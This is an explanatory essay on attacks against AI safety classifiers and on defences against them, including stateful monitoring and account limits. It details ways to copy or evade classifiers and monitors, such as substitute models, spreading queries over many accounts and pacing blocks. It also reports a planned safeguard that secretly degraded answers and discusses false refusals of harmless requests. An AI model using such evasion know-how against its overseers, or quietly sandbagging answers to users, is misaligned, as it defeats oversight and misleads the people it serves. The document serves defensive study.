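When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published lists of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block, such as ransomware and exploit development, and what they should allow, such as debugging and log analysis. It also listed subjects outside their scope, including game cheating and web scraping. Attackers probably gain little from these lists, because they already know that ransomware is harmful and can test borderline subjects by asking the model about them. Honest customers can use the lists to see whether the model will do their work.

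Confidence scores give an attacker more information than verdicts alone. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (Kumar and Mehta, 2017) describes how Florian Tramèr and colleagues copied classifiers from commercial services that returned a score with each answer. For logistic regression, the simplest kind, the logit of the score s, ln(s/(1 − s)), equals w · x + β, where x is the list of features, w the weights and β a constant. Each score therefore gives the attacker one linear equation in the weights and the constant. A classifier with d features has d + 1 of these unknowns, so the attacker can solve for them all with d + 1 well-chosen queries.

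If the toy spam filter that blocked messages when 3a + b exceeded 6 also returned the value of 3a + b − 6 as a score, an attacker could work out both weights and the threshold in three queries. A message with a = 0 and b = 0 would score −6, one with a = 1 and b = 0 would score −3, and one with a = 0 and b = 1 would score −5. With verdicts alone, finding the boundary along a single feature took 8 queries. Tramèr and colleagues could still copy classifiers without the scores, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

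Attackers also benefit from knowing which layer blocked a request. The attack in *STACK* that succeeded on 71% of harmful requests relied on this information. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) report in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* that the success rate fell to 33% when they developed the attack on one system and used it on another they could not observe. In the second case they had no feedback from the target at all, so the lack of layer information explains only part of the drop.

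To hide which layer refused a request, a developer has to give every refusal the same form and the same delay. This conflicts with streaming, because if a response stops halfway through, the user can tell that the prompt got past the input classifier and that something blocked the response.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One was that the system should not have to be secret, so that an enemy could capture it without causing trouble. Only the key, which users can change, has to stay secret. Security engineers call this Kerckhoffs's principle and often cite it against people who rely on hiding how their systems work.

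By this standard, classifiers are badly designed. Attackers who had the parameters defeated nearly all the image classifiers discussed earlier, and no company would expect its output classifier to work as well after publishing the parameters as it did before. But it isn't clear whether any classifier could meet the standard, because classifiers have nothing that works like a key.

A cryptographic key is hard to guess and easy to replace. A common length is 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. In a good cipher, a key with one wrong bit is as useless as one with every bit wrong, so an attacker can't find the right key gradually. If the key leaks, its owners can generate another in a fraction of a second, and the old key doesn't help anyone find the new one.

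Even an approximate copy of a classifier's boundary is useful to an attacker. The developer also can't move the boundary somewhere random, because it has to follow what people mean by "harmful", which is public. Suppose two separately trained classifiers each classify 99% of texts correctly. They can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they agree on at least 98% of texts. The more accurate the classifiers are, the less the developer changes by replacing one with the other.

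Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system's security shouldn't depend on a secret that attackers can discover and the owner can't easily change, such as a classifier's boundary. The principle doesn't require a company to publish everything, and developers have good reason to protect the parameters. But they should expect determined attackers to learn roughly where the boundary lies.

### Practising on a substitute

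Attackers who can't get a copy of a classifier can train a substitute and develop their attacks on it. This works because an input that fools one classifier tends to fool another trained on similar data, which is called transfer.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes an early attack on a hidden classifier, which recognized handwritten digits. MetaMind, an online machine-learning service, had trained the classifier automatically and returned only a label for each image, so the researchers couldn't see its design, parameters or scores. They sent it images, trained a substitute on the labels it returned, and altered other images until the substitute misclassified them. MetaMind's classifier misread 84.24% of the altered images, although people could still read them.

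This substitute started from 150 images in the same public collection as MetaMind's training data. To test whether that mattered, the researchers built a second one from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad and expanded to 6,400 labelled variants. The second substitute classified only 67% of ordinary digits correctly, but 78.72% of the images altered using it fooled MetaMind's classifier. Hiding the training data therefore gave little protection, since even an inaccurate substitute was good enough for developing the attack.

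Hiding the design may have helped more. In a separate test on their own classifier, Papernot and colleagues tried nine substitute designs, and the transfer rate ranged from 43% to 76%. The highest rate came from the substitute with the same design as the target.

Attackers can also succeed with few queries. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, used 800 queries to reach error rates of 96.19% on a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google.

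Measurements on safety classifiers vary much more. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports tests of the open classifier Llama Guard 2 on altered texts that had fooled smaller toxicity classifiers. Llama Guard received the texts directly, as an input classifier would. The attacks transferred 1.8–3.1% of the time on a collection of rude and offensive comments and 8–15% of the time on a collection about demographic groups. The rate was 31–42% among the toxic texts in the second collection.

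The paper attributes the difference to Llama Guard's categories, which include hate speech but not rudeness. Llama Guard flagged only about 6.5% of the toxic comments in the first collection before anyone altered them, so an attack had few correct verdicts to overturn. The higher rates are therefore better evidence for the situation an attacker would try to create, in which both classifiers have the same purpose.

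Transfer can also be very low. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), altered images caused false alarms in 75.6–85.9% of trials on the input classifier they targeted but in only 0.7–3.7% on three others. The classifiers used different components to read images, which probably explains much of the gap. But the study assumed the attacker was a rival company that wanted to disrupt one service without harming its own, so it did not test how well attacks designed to transfer would work.

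Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) report in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* that they imitated the safeguards of three commercial chat systems for under $85. However, they asked whole systems to score text, so the result is weak evidence about an isolated output classifier.

Theoretical work also gives reason to expect that attackers can copy classifiers. In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) prove that if a developer can efficiently learn a family of classifiers from examples, an attacker can efficiently copy any member of it from its verdicts. The attacker's task is easier in one respect. At least one classifier in the family must fit the verdicts perfectly, because a member of the family produced them, whereas real examples may not fit any of the classifiers perfectly.

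The theorem guarantees a copy that is accurate on average, which may not be enough for an attacker. Anthropic's production system would have refused about one exchange in 2,000, so a copy that never refused anything would agree with it 99.95% of the time and still be useless. To train a useful copy, an attacker needs many verdicts on texts near the boundary. These verdicts are harder to get from an output classifier because the language model has to write the texts.

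### Hidden and delayed verdicts

Hiding a classifier's verdicts is a stronger form of secrecy than hiding its parameters or scores, because attackers who can't tell which attempts were blocked can't label examples for a substitute model or tell whether a change helped. Lowd and Meek's spammers had to add roughly 4 to 17 times as many words without feedback as with the most feedback. The attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* needed only the verdicts of the classifiers it targeted, not their parameters or scores.

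Hiding the verdicts is much harder than hiding the classifier, because a user who gets no response can infer that the system blocked the request. A developer could disguise blocks as technical faults, but the disguise fails if the user tries again. If genuine faults affect 1% of requests, the chance of three independent faults in a row is one in a million. Someone who sees three failures on the same request, and none on other requests, can be nearly certain that the system blocked it.

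The developer could instead release every response and review it afterwards. The attacker then can't infer the verdict from receiving a response, but if the response contains the one piece of information they needed, the review comes too late. Later review is more useful against projects that need many answers, because the developer can ban the account before the work is finished. A ban also reveals a verdict, though if it follows hundreds of requests, the attacker can't easily tell which of them led to it.

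Holding every response until the review is complete would prevent that damage, but it would also make honest users wait. The attacker would still learn the verdict, so the delay only slows the search. With a delay of one day, the 8-step binary search over 256 intervals would take 8 days. But an attacker could send 15 evenly spaced queries at once to narrow the search to 16 intervals, and another 15 the next day to find the right one. That takes 30 queries instead of 8, but only two days. Delay therefore works best when queries are also expensive or limited.

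### Substituted answers

When the classifier flags a response as harmful, the system can return a weaker one instead of returning nothing. This hides the classifier's verdict if the user can't tell that the response was replaced.

Hidden substitution works better when the attacker can't check the answer. Someone who asks for code can run it, but someone who asks for help with a weapon usually has no such test and might waste months on a bad answer. Substitution could therefore be most effective against the people who most worry developers of weapons classifiers, at least if those people lack the expertise to notice.

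Anthropic planned a hidden safeguard of this kind for Fable 5, though it covered AI development rather than weapons. The model's system card, a 319-page safety document, disclosed that Fable 5 would weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, without telling users. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash from researchers, developers and policy experts within hours of the release. Critics objected that users could receive a deliberately poor answer without knowing it.

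Anthropic soon reversed the policy. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that the company told Wired it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic would now visibly send requests flagged by this safeguard to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should stop restricting this category altogether.

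Anthropic also tells users when it blocks a cybersecurity request and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic later said that its biology safeguards send blocked requests to Opus 5. By the time of Fable 5.2, Anthropic still intended most switches between models to be visible, but it blocked some requests outright, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Opus 5 users can turn off automatic switching. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message and try again.

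This gives an attacker about as clear a verdict as possible. But hiding it might achieve little against a skilled attacker who can recognise a weaker model's answer, and honest users benefit from knowing which model they are talking to. Anthropic tries to discourage repeated attempts in other ways. For example, it describes its billing rule for requests blocked before any response as a way to disrupt coordinated attacks.

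OpenAI has also sent suspicious requests to a weaker model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company may reroute them to GPT-5.2, including some from security professionals doing legitimate work. A post in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quotes OpenAI as still planning to add notices throughout Codex, its coding agent, telling users about the rerouting. At least some users were getting a weaker model before those notices were ready.

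### Random verdicts

A developer who can't hide verdicts could make them less reliable. Suppose the classifier blocks one text with probability p and another with probability p + d, and the attacker wants to know which is more likely to pass. They send each text n times and compare the shares that the classifier blocks. The standard error of the difference between those shares, which measures how much it varies by chance, is at most

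√(1/(2n))

For the true difference d to be twice this size, the attacker needs

n = 2/d²

queries per text. If d is 0.1, that is 200 queries. If d is 0.01, it is 20,000. Noise that makes the difference ten times smaller makes the attacker do a hundred times as much work.

A useful classifier must block harmful texts far more often than harmless ones, so the developer can't make d small everywhere and can add noise only near the boundary. Suppose the probability of blocking rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the score goes from 0.4 to 0.6. Two texts in that range whose scores differ by 0.01 then have a d of 0.05, and an attacker needs about 800 queries on each to tell them apart.

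But an attacker may not need such a fine comparison. In the same example, the classifier blocks only 95% of attempts to submit a harmful text that scores 0.59, so the text gets through once in 20 tries on average. Deriving the random number from the text, as the Philips inventors did with images, makes exact repeats useless, but an attacker can still average the verdicts over many slightly different wordings.

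### When randomising helps

Another option is to choose at random between two classifiers for each text. Vorobeychik and Li worked out when this is worthwhile. Let the system use classifier 1 with probability p and classifier 2 otherwise, and let Δ be the share of texts on which they disagree. The attacker finds a text that fools one classifier, and Vorobeychik and Li assume that it also fools the other with probability 1 − Δ. The attack then succeeds with probability

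1 − Δ + pΔ if it targets classifier 1

1 − pΔ if it targets classifier 2

An attacker chooses whichever is larger. The developer does best by setting p = 1/2, which makes the two equal, and the attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2. This even split is best regardless of how accurate each classifier is.

Choosing at random between two classifiers helps little when both are accurate. If each is wrong on 1% of texts, they disagree on at most 2%, so the attack still succeeds at least 99% of the time. Vorobeychik and Li saw the same effect when they trained pairs of spam filters on Enron emails. Random choice made the system harder to copy, but the advantage shrank as the filters learned from more data and became more alike.

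The result is different for indiscriminate attacks, where the attacker alters a broad class of inputs without choosing one that fools a particular classifier. Against these attacks, the developer should usually use the more accurate classifier every time. Randomising between two classifiers doesn't help if an attacker can find a text that fools both.

The 99% figure may be too pessimistic, because two classifiers that agree on nearly all ordinary texts can disagree more often on texts built to fool one of them. For example, only 2 of 500 malicious files that evaded PDFrate also evaded Hidost. Choosing randomly between the two classifiers would have let such files through about half the time. Blocking every file that either classifier flagged would have stopped nearly all of them, so a developer with two classifiers this different should normally run both. Random choice makes more sense when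 running both would take too much computing or cause too many false alarms.

A developer can also randomise the threshold. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, 2014) found that this forces a rational attacker to use less efficient attacks and substantially lowers the detector's expected losses. Its examples come from network intrusion detection. Randomising should work best when an attacker loses a lot by failing. A chatbot user who can try again for a few cents has much less reason to choose a less effective attack that is less likely to be caught.

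### Who pays for secrecy

Most of the people a classifier blocks are probably honest, because dangerous requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, as in the earlier hypothetical example, and the system refuses 0.05% of traffic, as Anthropic's production system would have done, at least four in five of the refused requests are harmless. Secretly giving weaker answers instead of refusing would mislead the people who made those harmless requests.

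If a developer hides the classifier's verdicts, users flagged by mistake might act on a bad answer without looking for a better one. They also couldn't appeal a decision they didn't know about, and the developer would lose the complaints that help it find false alarms.

Hidden substitution would also mislead outside testers. A researcher measuring the model's skill in a restricted subject might unknowingly measure the substitute and conclude that the model is less capable than it is. Testers who don't know the rules can't tell whether a block was a mistake or intended.

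Companies can reduce this drawback of secrecy by giving selected testers more information than the public gets. Anthropic has promised to share new safeguards with government partners for independent testing, and invites other researchers to submit possible jailbreaks through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws. But everyone else then has to trust the people with access.

The case for withholding details is strongest when they would help attackers but not customers. A customer whose software has stopped working has little use for the classifier's parameters or its exact score, but either could save an attacker thousands of queries. The same is true of a working jailbreak that the developer hasn't fixed yet. Customers do need to know that a classifier blocked their request, which policy it applied and how to appeal. An attacker could probably have inferred most of this from the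 missing answer.

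## Monitoring across queries and accounts

An attacker who can see a classifier's verdicts can use them to search for a query that gets through, but the company receives every attempt. If each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, about 1,000 queries are blocked on average before the first one succeeds. A classifier that scores each exchange alone cannot use this evidence, because it gives the thousandth variant of a request the same score it would have given if that variant had come first. For this reason, UK AISI called for monitoring across traffic after its automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers.

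Honest users are rarely blocked many times. Anthropic's production system would have refused about one exchange in 2,000, so users who send 1,000 messages should average 0.5 blocks each. If blocks were independent, fewer than one such user in a billion would get ten or more. But blocks depend heavily on the subject. A toxicologist whose messages trigger the classifier 2% of the time would expect 20 blocks in 1,000 messages. A high count therefore shows that someone keeps approaching the decision boundary, but the reason may be legitimate work rather than an attack.

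### A verdict that depends on the past

For an ordinary classifier, the verdict on the t-th query, xₜ, is C(xₜ), where 1 means block and 0 means allow. A stateful monitor also has a stored state, S, which holds whatever it keeps about earlier queries. Its verdict is

C(xₜ, Sₜ₋₁)

and each query then updates the state by some rule U:

Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The state starts empty. In a simple monitor, S is the number of blocks an account has received, U adds one after each block, and C refuses everything from an account that has reached 100 blocks.

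Even with fixed parameters and a fixed threshold, a classifier that takes earlier queries into account may block text that it previously allowed. This weakens both binary search and repeated guessing, which rely on the classifier behaving the same way each time. If an account is closed after 100 blocked attempts, an attacker whose attempts each have a one-in-1,000 chance of success has only about a 10% chance of succeeding before then.

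### From images to text

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed this kind of monitor for image classifiers, which, like input classifiers, read what the user submits. To fool an image classifier, an attacker usually sends thousands of slightly different versions of one picture. The monitor converted each image into 256 numbers in a way that kept rotated or brightened copies close together. It then measured each image's average distance to the 50 most similar images from the same account. If the distance was too small, the service would cancel the account.

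Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but one averaged 14,720 queries and 288 alarms, and the other averaged 325,200 queries and 6,377 alarms. Both set off about one alarm for every 51 queries, close to the maximum rate for a monitor that needs 50 earlier images for comparison. The most successful attack designed to avoid the monitor worked 76% of the time and set off 97 alarms per success. Chen and colleagues therefore measured how many accounts an attacker would need.

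The monitor kept a separate history for each account. An attacker with about 300 accounts could therefore run the shorter of the two standard attacks without setting off any alarms, by sending no more than 50 queries from each. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) accordingly says that an attacker with several accounts can bypass the scheme. But an attacker who did set off the alarms would lose about the same number of accounts to cancellation. Either way, the protection comes from the price of accounts. An attacker who practises on a substitute model and sends only the finished image avoids that cost.

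Honest users can also send similar images. Lee and colleagues give the example of security camera frames, which look nearly identical for hours. They suggest checking whether each query seems to depend on the answers to earlier ones, as it does in an attacker's search but not in a video. In their tests this kept false alarms to at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier method, though 6% is still far too high for a chatbot. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks such monitors can detect at a given false alarm rate.

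Monitoring across queries is harder with text. Two requests can mean the same thing without sharing a word, so the monitor has to compare meanings. Honest users also often send similar requests, because students get the same homework and companies fill one template with thousands of different names. Since attackers can use many accounts, the monitor has to search for related queries across the whole service, where they may be a tiny fraction of the traffic.

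### Keeping a record of what a user has obtained

A stateful monitor can also look for harmful projects that a user has divided into harmless-looking requests. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models and found that such projects succeeded 18.7% of the time in a single request and 37.4% of the time when divided among separate sessions.

The monitor Magnet reads only the model's responses, so it is in effect an output classifier that keeps a record of each user across sessions. Experts first list the components that each kind of harmful project requires. A language model then checks which of them appear in each session's responses and records the result as a string of ones and zeros. For a project with five components, if one session gives 10000 and another gives 00100, the user's record becomes 10100, or two components out of five. Harmless sessions and repeated requests cannot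 erase a one. Magnet flags the user when the record covers a large enough share of the components.

In a test with 336 scenarios, Magnet caught 75.0% of attacks, while a detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6%. About 95% of Magnet's flags were correct, almost the same as for the simpler detector, but that figure depends on how common attacks are. If half the scenarios were attacks, Magnet flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. At that error rate, a service where one user in 10,000 is an attacker would flag more than 350 innocent users for each attacker. Magnet also detects only projects that experts have listed in advance, and it assumes that the attacker uses one account.

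### Comparing conversations from different accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor for attackers who spread their work over many accounts. The paper cites a campaign in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty targets by giving it small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

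The monitor starts with an ordinary exchange classifier, which gives the current conversation a suspicion score between 0 and 1. It also computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the conversation's meaning, and compares it with the centres of clusters of related conversations from all accounts. The conversation joins the nearest cluster if it is close enough and otherwise starts a new one. A second language model reads the most suspicious conversations in the cluster together, but only if the current conversation's score is high or the sum of the cluster's highest scores is high enough.

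In a made-up example, five accounts each have a conversation that scores 0.4. None reaches the individual threshold of 0.7, but their total of 2.0 exceeds the cluster threshold of 1.8, so the second model reviews them. The system stays fast because it compares each conversation with a limited number of cluster centres instead of every earlier conversation. About 99% of requests had negligible extra delay.

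Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated attacks that used cybersecurity exercises. They hid the attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it.

| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
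| 100 times | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

With 100 times as much harmless traffic, the stateful monitor could catch 85% of attacks with less than half as many false alarms as the ordinary monitor. It also cut the time to detection from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4, though part of that gain may come from stricter settings, because the ordinary monitor in that comparison caught only 68.3% of attacks. An attacker could still get a good deal of help in 25 steps.

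The monitor performed worse as harmless traffic grew. With 10 times as much harmless traffic as harmful, it caught 81–87% of attacks while refusing at most about 3% of harmless conversations, but with 100 times as much, it had to refuse 4.3% to catch 85%. A real service has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and Brown and colleagues expect the monitor's advantage to narrow as harmless traffic becomes very large.

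The false-alarm rates are also far too high for ordinary use, though the test policy was deliberately strict. At the 1.47% setting, the monitor would refuse about 400 of the 27,200 harmless conversations that accompanied 272 harmful ones. Even if it caught every harmful conversation, most of its refusals would be mistakes. A company could tolerate such rates more easily if it reviewed flagged conversations more closely instead of refusing them.

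Six red-teamers with full access to the monitor then attacked successive versions for two months, and Brown and colleagues fixed weaknesses the red-teamers found. Unexpectedly, the monitor also helped to catch ordinary jailbreaks, because people developing a jailbreak reused variants of it across sessions and accounts. This is encouraging for detecting attackers as they search for a jailbreak, but the evidence comes from only those six people.

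Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that adding this kind of monitor to an input classifier cut one automated attack's success rate from 77% to 0%. But attacks adapted to the monitor had success rates of up to 100%.

### When nothing links the accounts

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) covers a related problem, in which a group of accounts collects a model's answers to train a copy. Companies first try to link such accounts through payment, device and network records. Khilar asks what a company can still learn from the queries alone if those records don't link the accounts.

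Monitoring across accounts is difficult mainly because honest users also act in groups. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts may send similar prompts from several accounts. If the monitor is set to avoid flagging even the most coordinated honest group it normally encounters, it will also miss any attack campaign that stands out less than that group.

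Suppose an honest group whose queries look exactly like the campaign's appears in a fraction π of weeks. If the monitor catches the campaign with probability q, it must also flag that honest group with probability q, which produces false alarms in at least πq of weeks. A monitor that allows false alarms in at most a fraction α of weeks therefore has

q ≤ α/π

If a harmless group of accounts that the monitor cannot distinguish from the attacker's appears in one week out of five, and the company accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the monitor can catch the campaign at most 5% of the time. Improving the monitor can raise this limit only if the new version uses information that distinguishes the two groups.

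Khilar tested several detectors on real chat logs, with 50 cooperating accounts that each sent as many queries as a typical user. On 17 weeks of data not used in the design, the detectors caught simple campaigns 86–100% of the time, with false alarms in about 2% of tests. When the accounts mixed in ordinary queries, the best detector caught 50–96% of campaigns, but two others caught none. No detector caught the hardest campaign more than 4% of the time.

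In these tests, however, the cooperating accounts made up 14–50% of the accounts the monitor was watching. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no usable detector. On a service with ten million users, 3,000 accounts would be only 0.03%. The detectors also flagged honest teams that were testing a model from several accounts, because their queries looked the same as a copying campaign's.

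Attackers can poison a monitor's stored state, much as they can poison training data. Khilar's monitor drew its baseline for normal activity from recent weeks, so a campaign that grew slowly during those weeks became part of the baseline. This cut the best detector's success rate from 98% to 32%. Khilar advises companies to keep older, frozen reference data alongside the recent data.

In one respect, a search for jailbreaks should be easier to notice than an attempt to copy a model, because the search produces many blocked queries. But someone copying a model needs thousands of useful answers, and avoiding detection limits how much the copy improves. In Khilar's tests, campaigns that evaded every detector gave the copy at most 42% of the improvement it got from a detectable campaign. An attacker who needs only one dangerous answer wouldn't face that limit once the search had succeeded.

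### Making accounts expensive

An attacker can reword a query almost for free, but usually has to pay for a new account. Suppose a search produces 300,000 blocked queries and the company suspends an account after 100 of them. The attacker then needs 300,000/100 = 3,000 accounts. With a lower limit, the attacker needs more accounts, but the company also suspends honest users sooner. The table shows how many messages an honest user could send, on average, before reaching the limit.

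| Blocks before suspension | Accounts the attacker needs | Messages, user blocked 0.05% of the time | Messages, user blocked 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 2,000,000 | 50,000 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 200,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 500 |

With a limit of 10 blocks, a toxicologist could lose their account within weeks. A company could set different limits for different subjects, or count only the most serious blocks, but an attacker might then pose as a toxicologist.

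Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, express the attacker's cost as

cost = (all queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × cost of a flag)

Suppose an account costs $2 and is suspended after 100 flags, so each flag costs the attacker two cents. If a search takes 600,000 queries at a twentieth of a cent each, and half of them are flagged, the attacker would spend $300 on queries and $6,000 on accounts. Suspensions would make the search 21 times as expensive. But an attacker who triggers fewer flags needs fewer accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues calculated that, with a limit of seven flags per account, one attack on an image classifier would need about 25 accounts and another about 12.

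An organised group can obtain three thousand accounts. Khilar cites a campaign reported by Anthropic that relayed almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six requests per account per day. No limit on individual accounts would catch such light use.

Linking accounts can considerably increase the number an attacker needs. If each suspension also led the company to suspend nine other accounts with the same payment card or device, the attacker would lose ten accounts for every 100 flags and need 30,000 in total. Query monitoring can then find more of the attacker's accounts. Starting from 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method found 96–100% of them, but it was also given the campaign's size and used thresholds chosen with hindsight.

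Cancelling an account also reveals information about the monitor, so a delay can help, as with hidden verdicts. Chen and colleagues suggested cancelling accounts only when their number of queries reaches a power of two. If no account is used for more than 2²⁰ queries, a cancellation can happen at only 21 points, so each one reveals at most log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits about how the monitor measures similarity. But the delay may let an attacker make up to twice as many queries from each account.

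### The burden on honest users

Identity checks make accounts harder to replace, because a suspended attacker needs another person's documents as well as another email address. Anthropic has begun to require them for some uses to prevent abuse, enforce usage policies and meet legal obligations, according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. Identity checks probably deter casual attackers more than criminal groups, which can buy or borrow identities. They also exclude honest people who lack suitable documents or don't want a company to connect their name with their questions.

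The monitor must store past queries, which creates a privacy risk even for users it never flags. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by storing a short numerical summary of each image and deleting it after a set time. A company could likewise delete conversations quickly but keep the number of blocks longer. Comparing conversations from different accounts requires more information, and Khilar warns that pooling everyone's queries can let private information leak.

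Deleting data sooner protects privacy but helps patient attackers. Suppose the company deletes its record of each block after 30 days, the same length of time that Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data. An attacker could stop at 99 blocks per account each month and never lose an account. Producing 300,000 blocks would then take about 3,030 account-months, or roughly 250 accounts for a year instead of 3,000 accounts at once. But the company might update the classifier before the attacker finished this slower search.

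Companies already suspend accounts on a large scale. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources* takes the 1.45 million figure from Anthropic's earlier disclosures. These totals are weak evidence about classifiers because Anthropic also bans accounts for other reasons, such as being created from an unsupported location (*Safeguards warnings and appeals*).

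It is hard to tell how many bans are mistakes. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals between July and December 2025 and overturned 1,700 bans. That is 3.3% of appeals and about 0.12% of all bans in the period. At that rate, Anthropic would reverse about 13,000 of 11.4 million bans. The true share of wrongful bans could be much higher, since many people don't appeal and Anthropic judges the appeals itself.

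A wrongful ban usually does more damage than a wrongly blocked message, because the user loses access to the whole service. Khilar recommends that a person review each case before the company acts. At 11.4 million bans in six months, or about 63,000 a day, reviewing each case for five minutes would require more than 650 reviewers working eight hours every day. A company could automate the obvious cases, such as thousands of new accounts sending the same prompt, and reserve human review for established customers whose work might explain the blocks.
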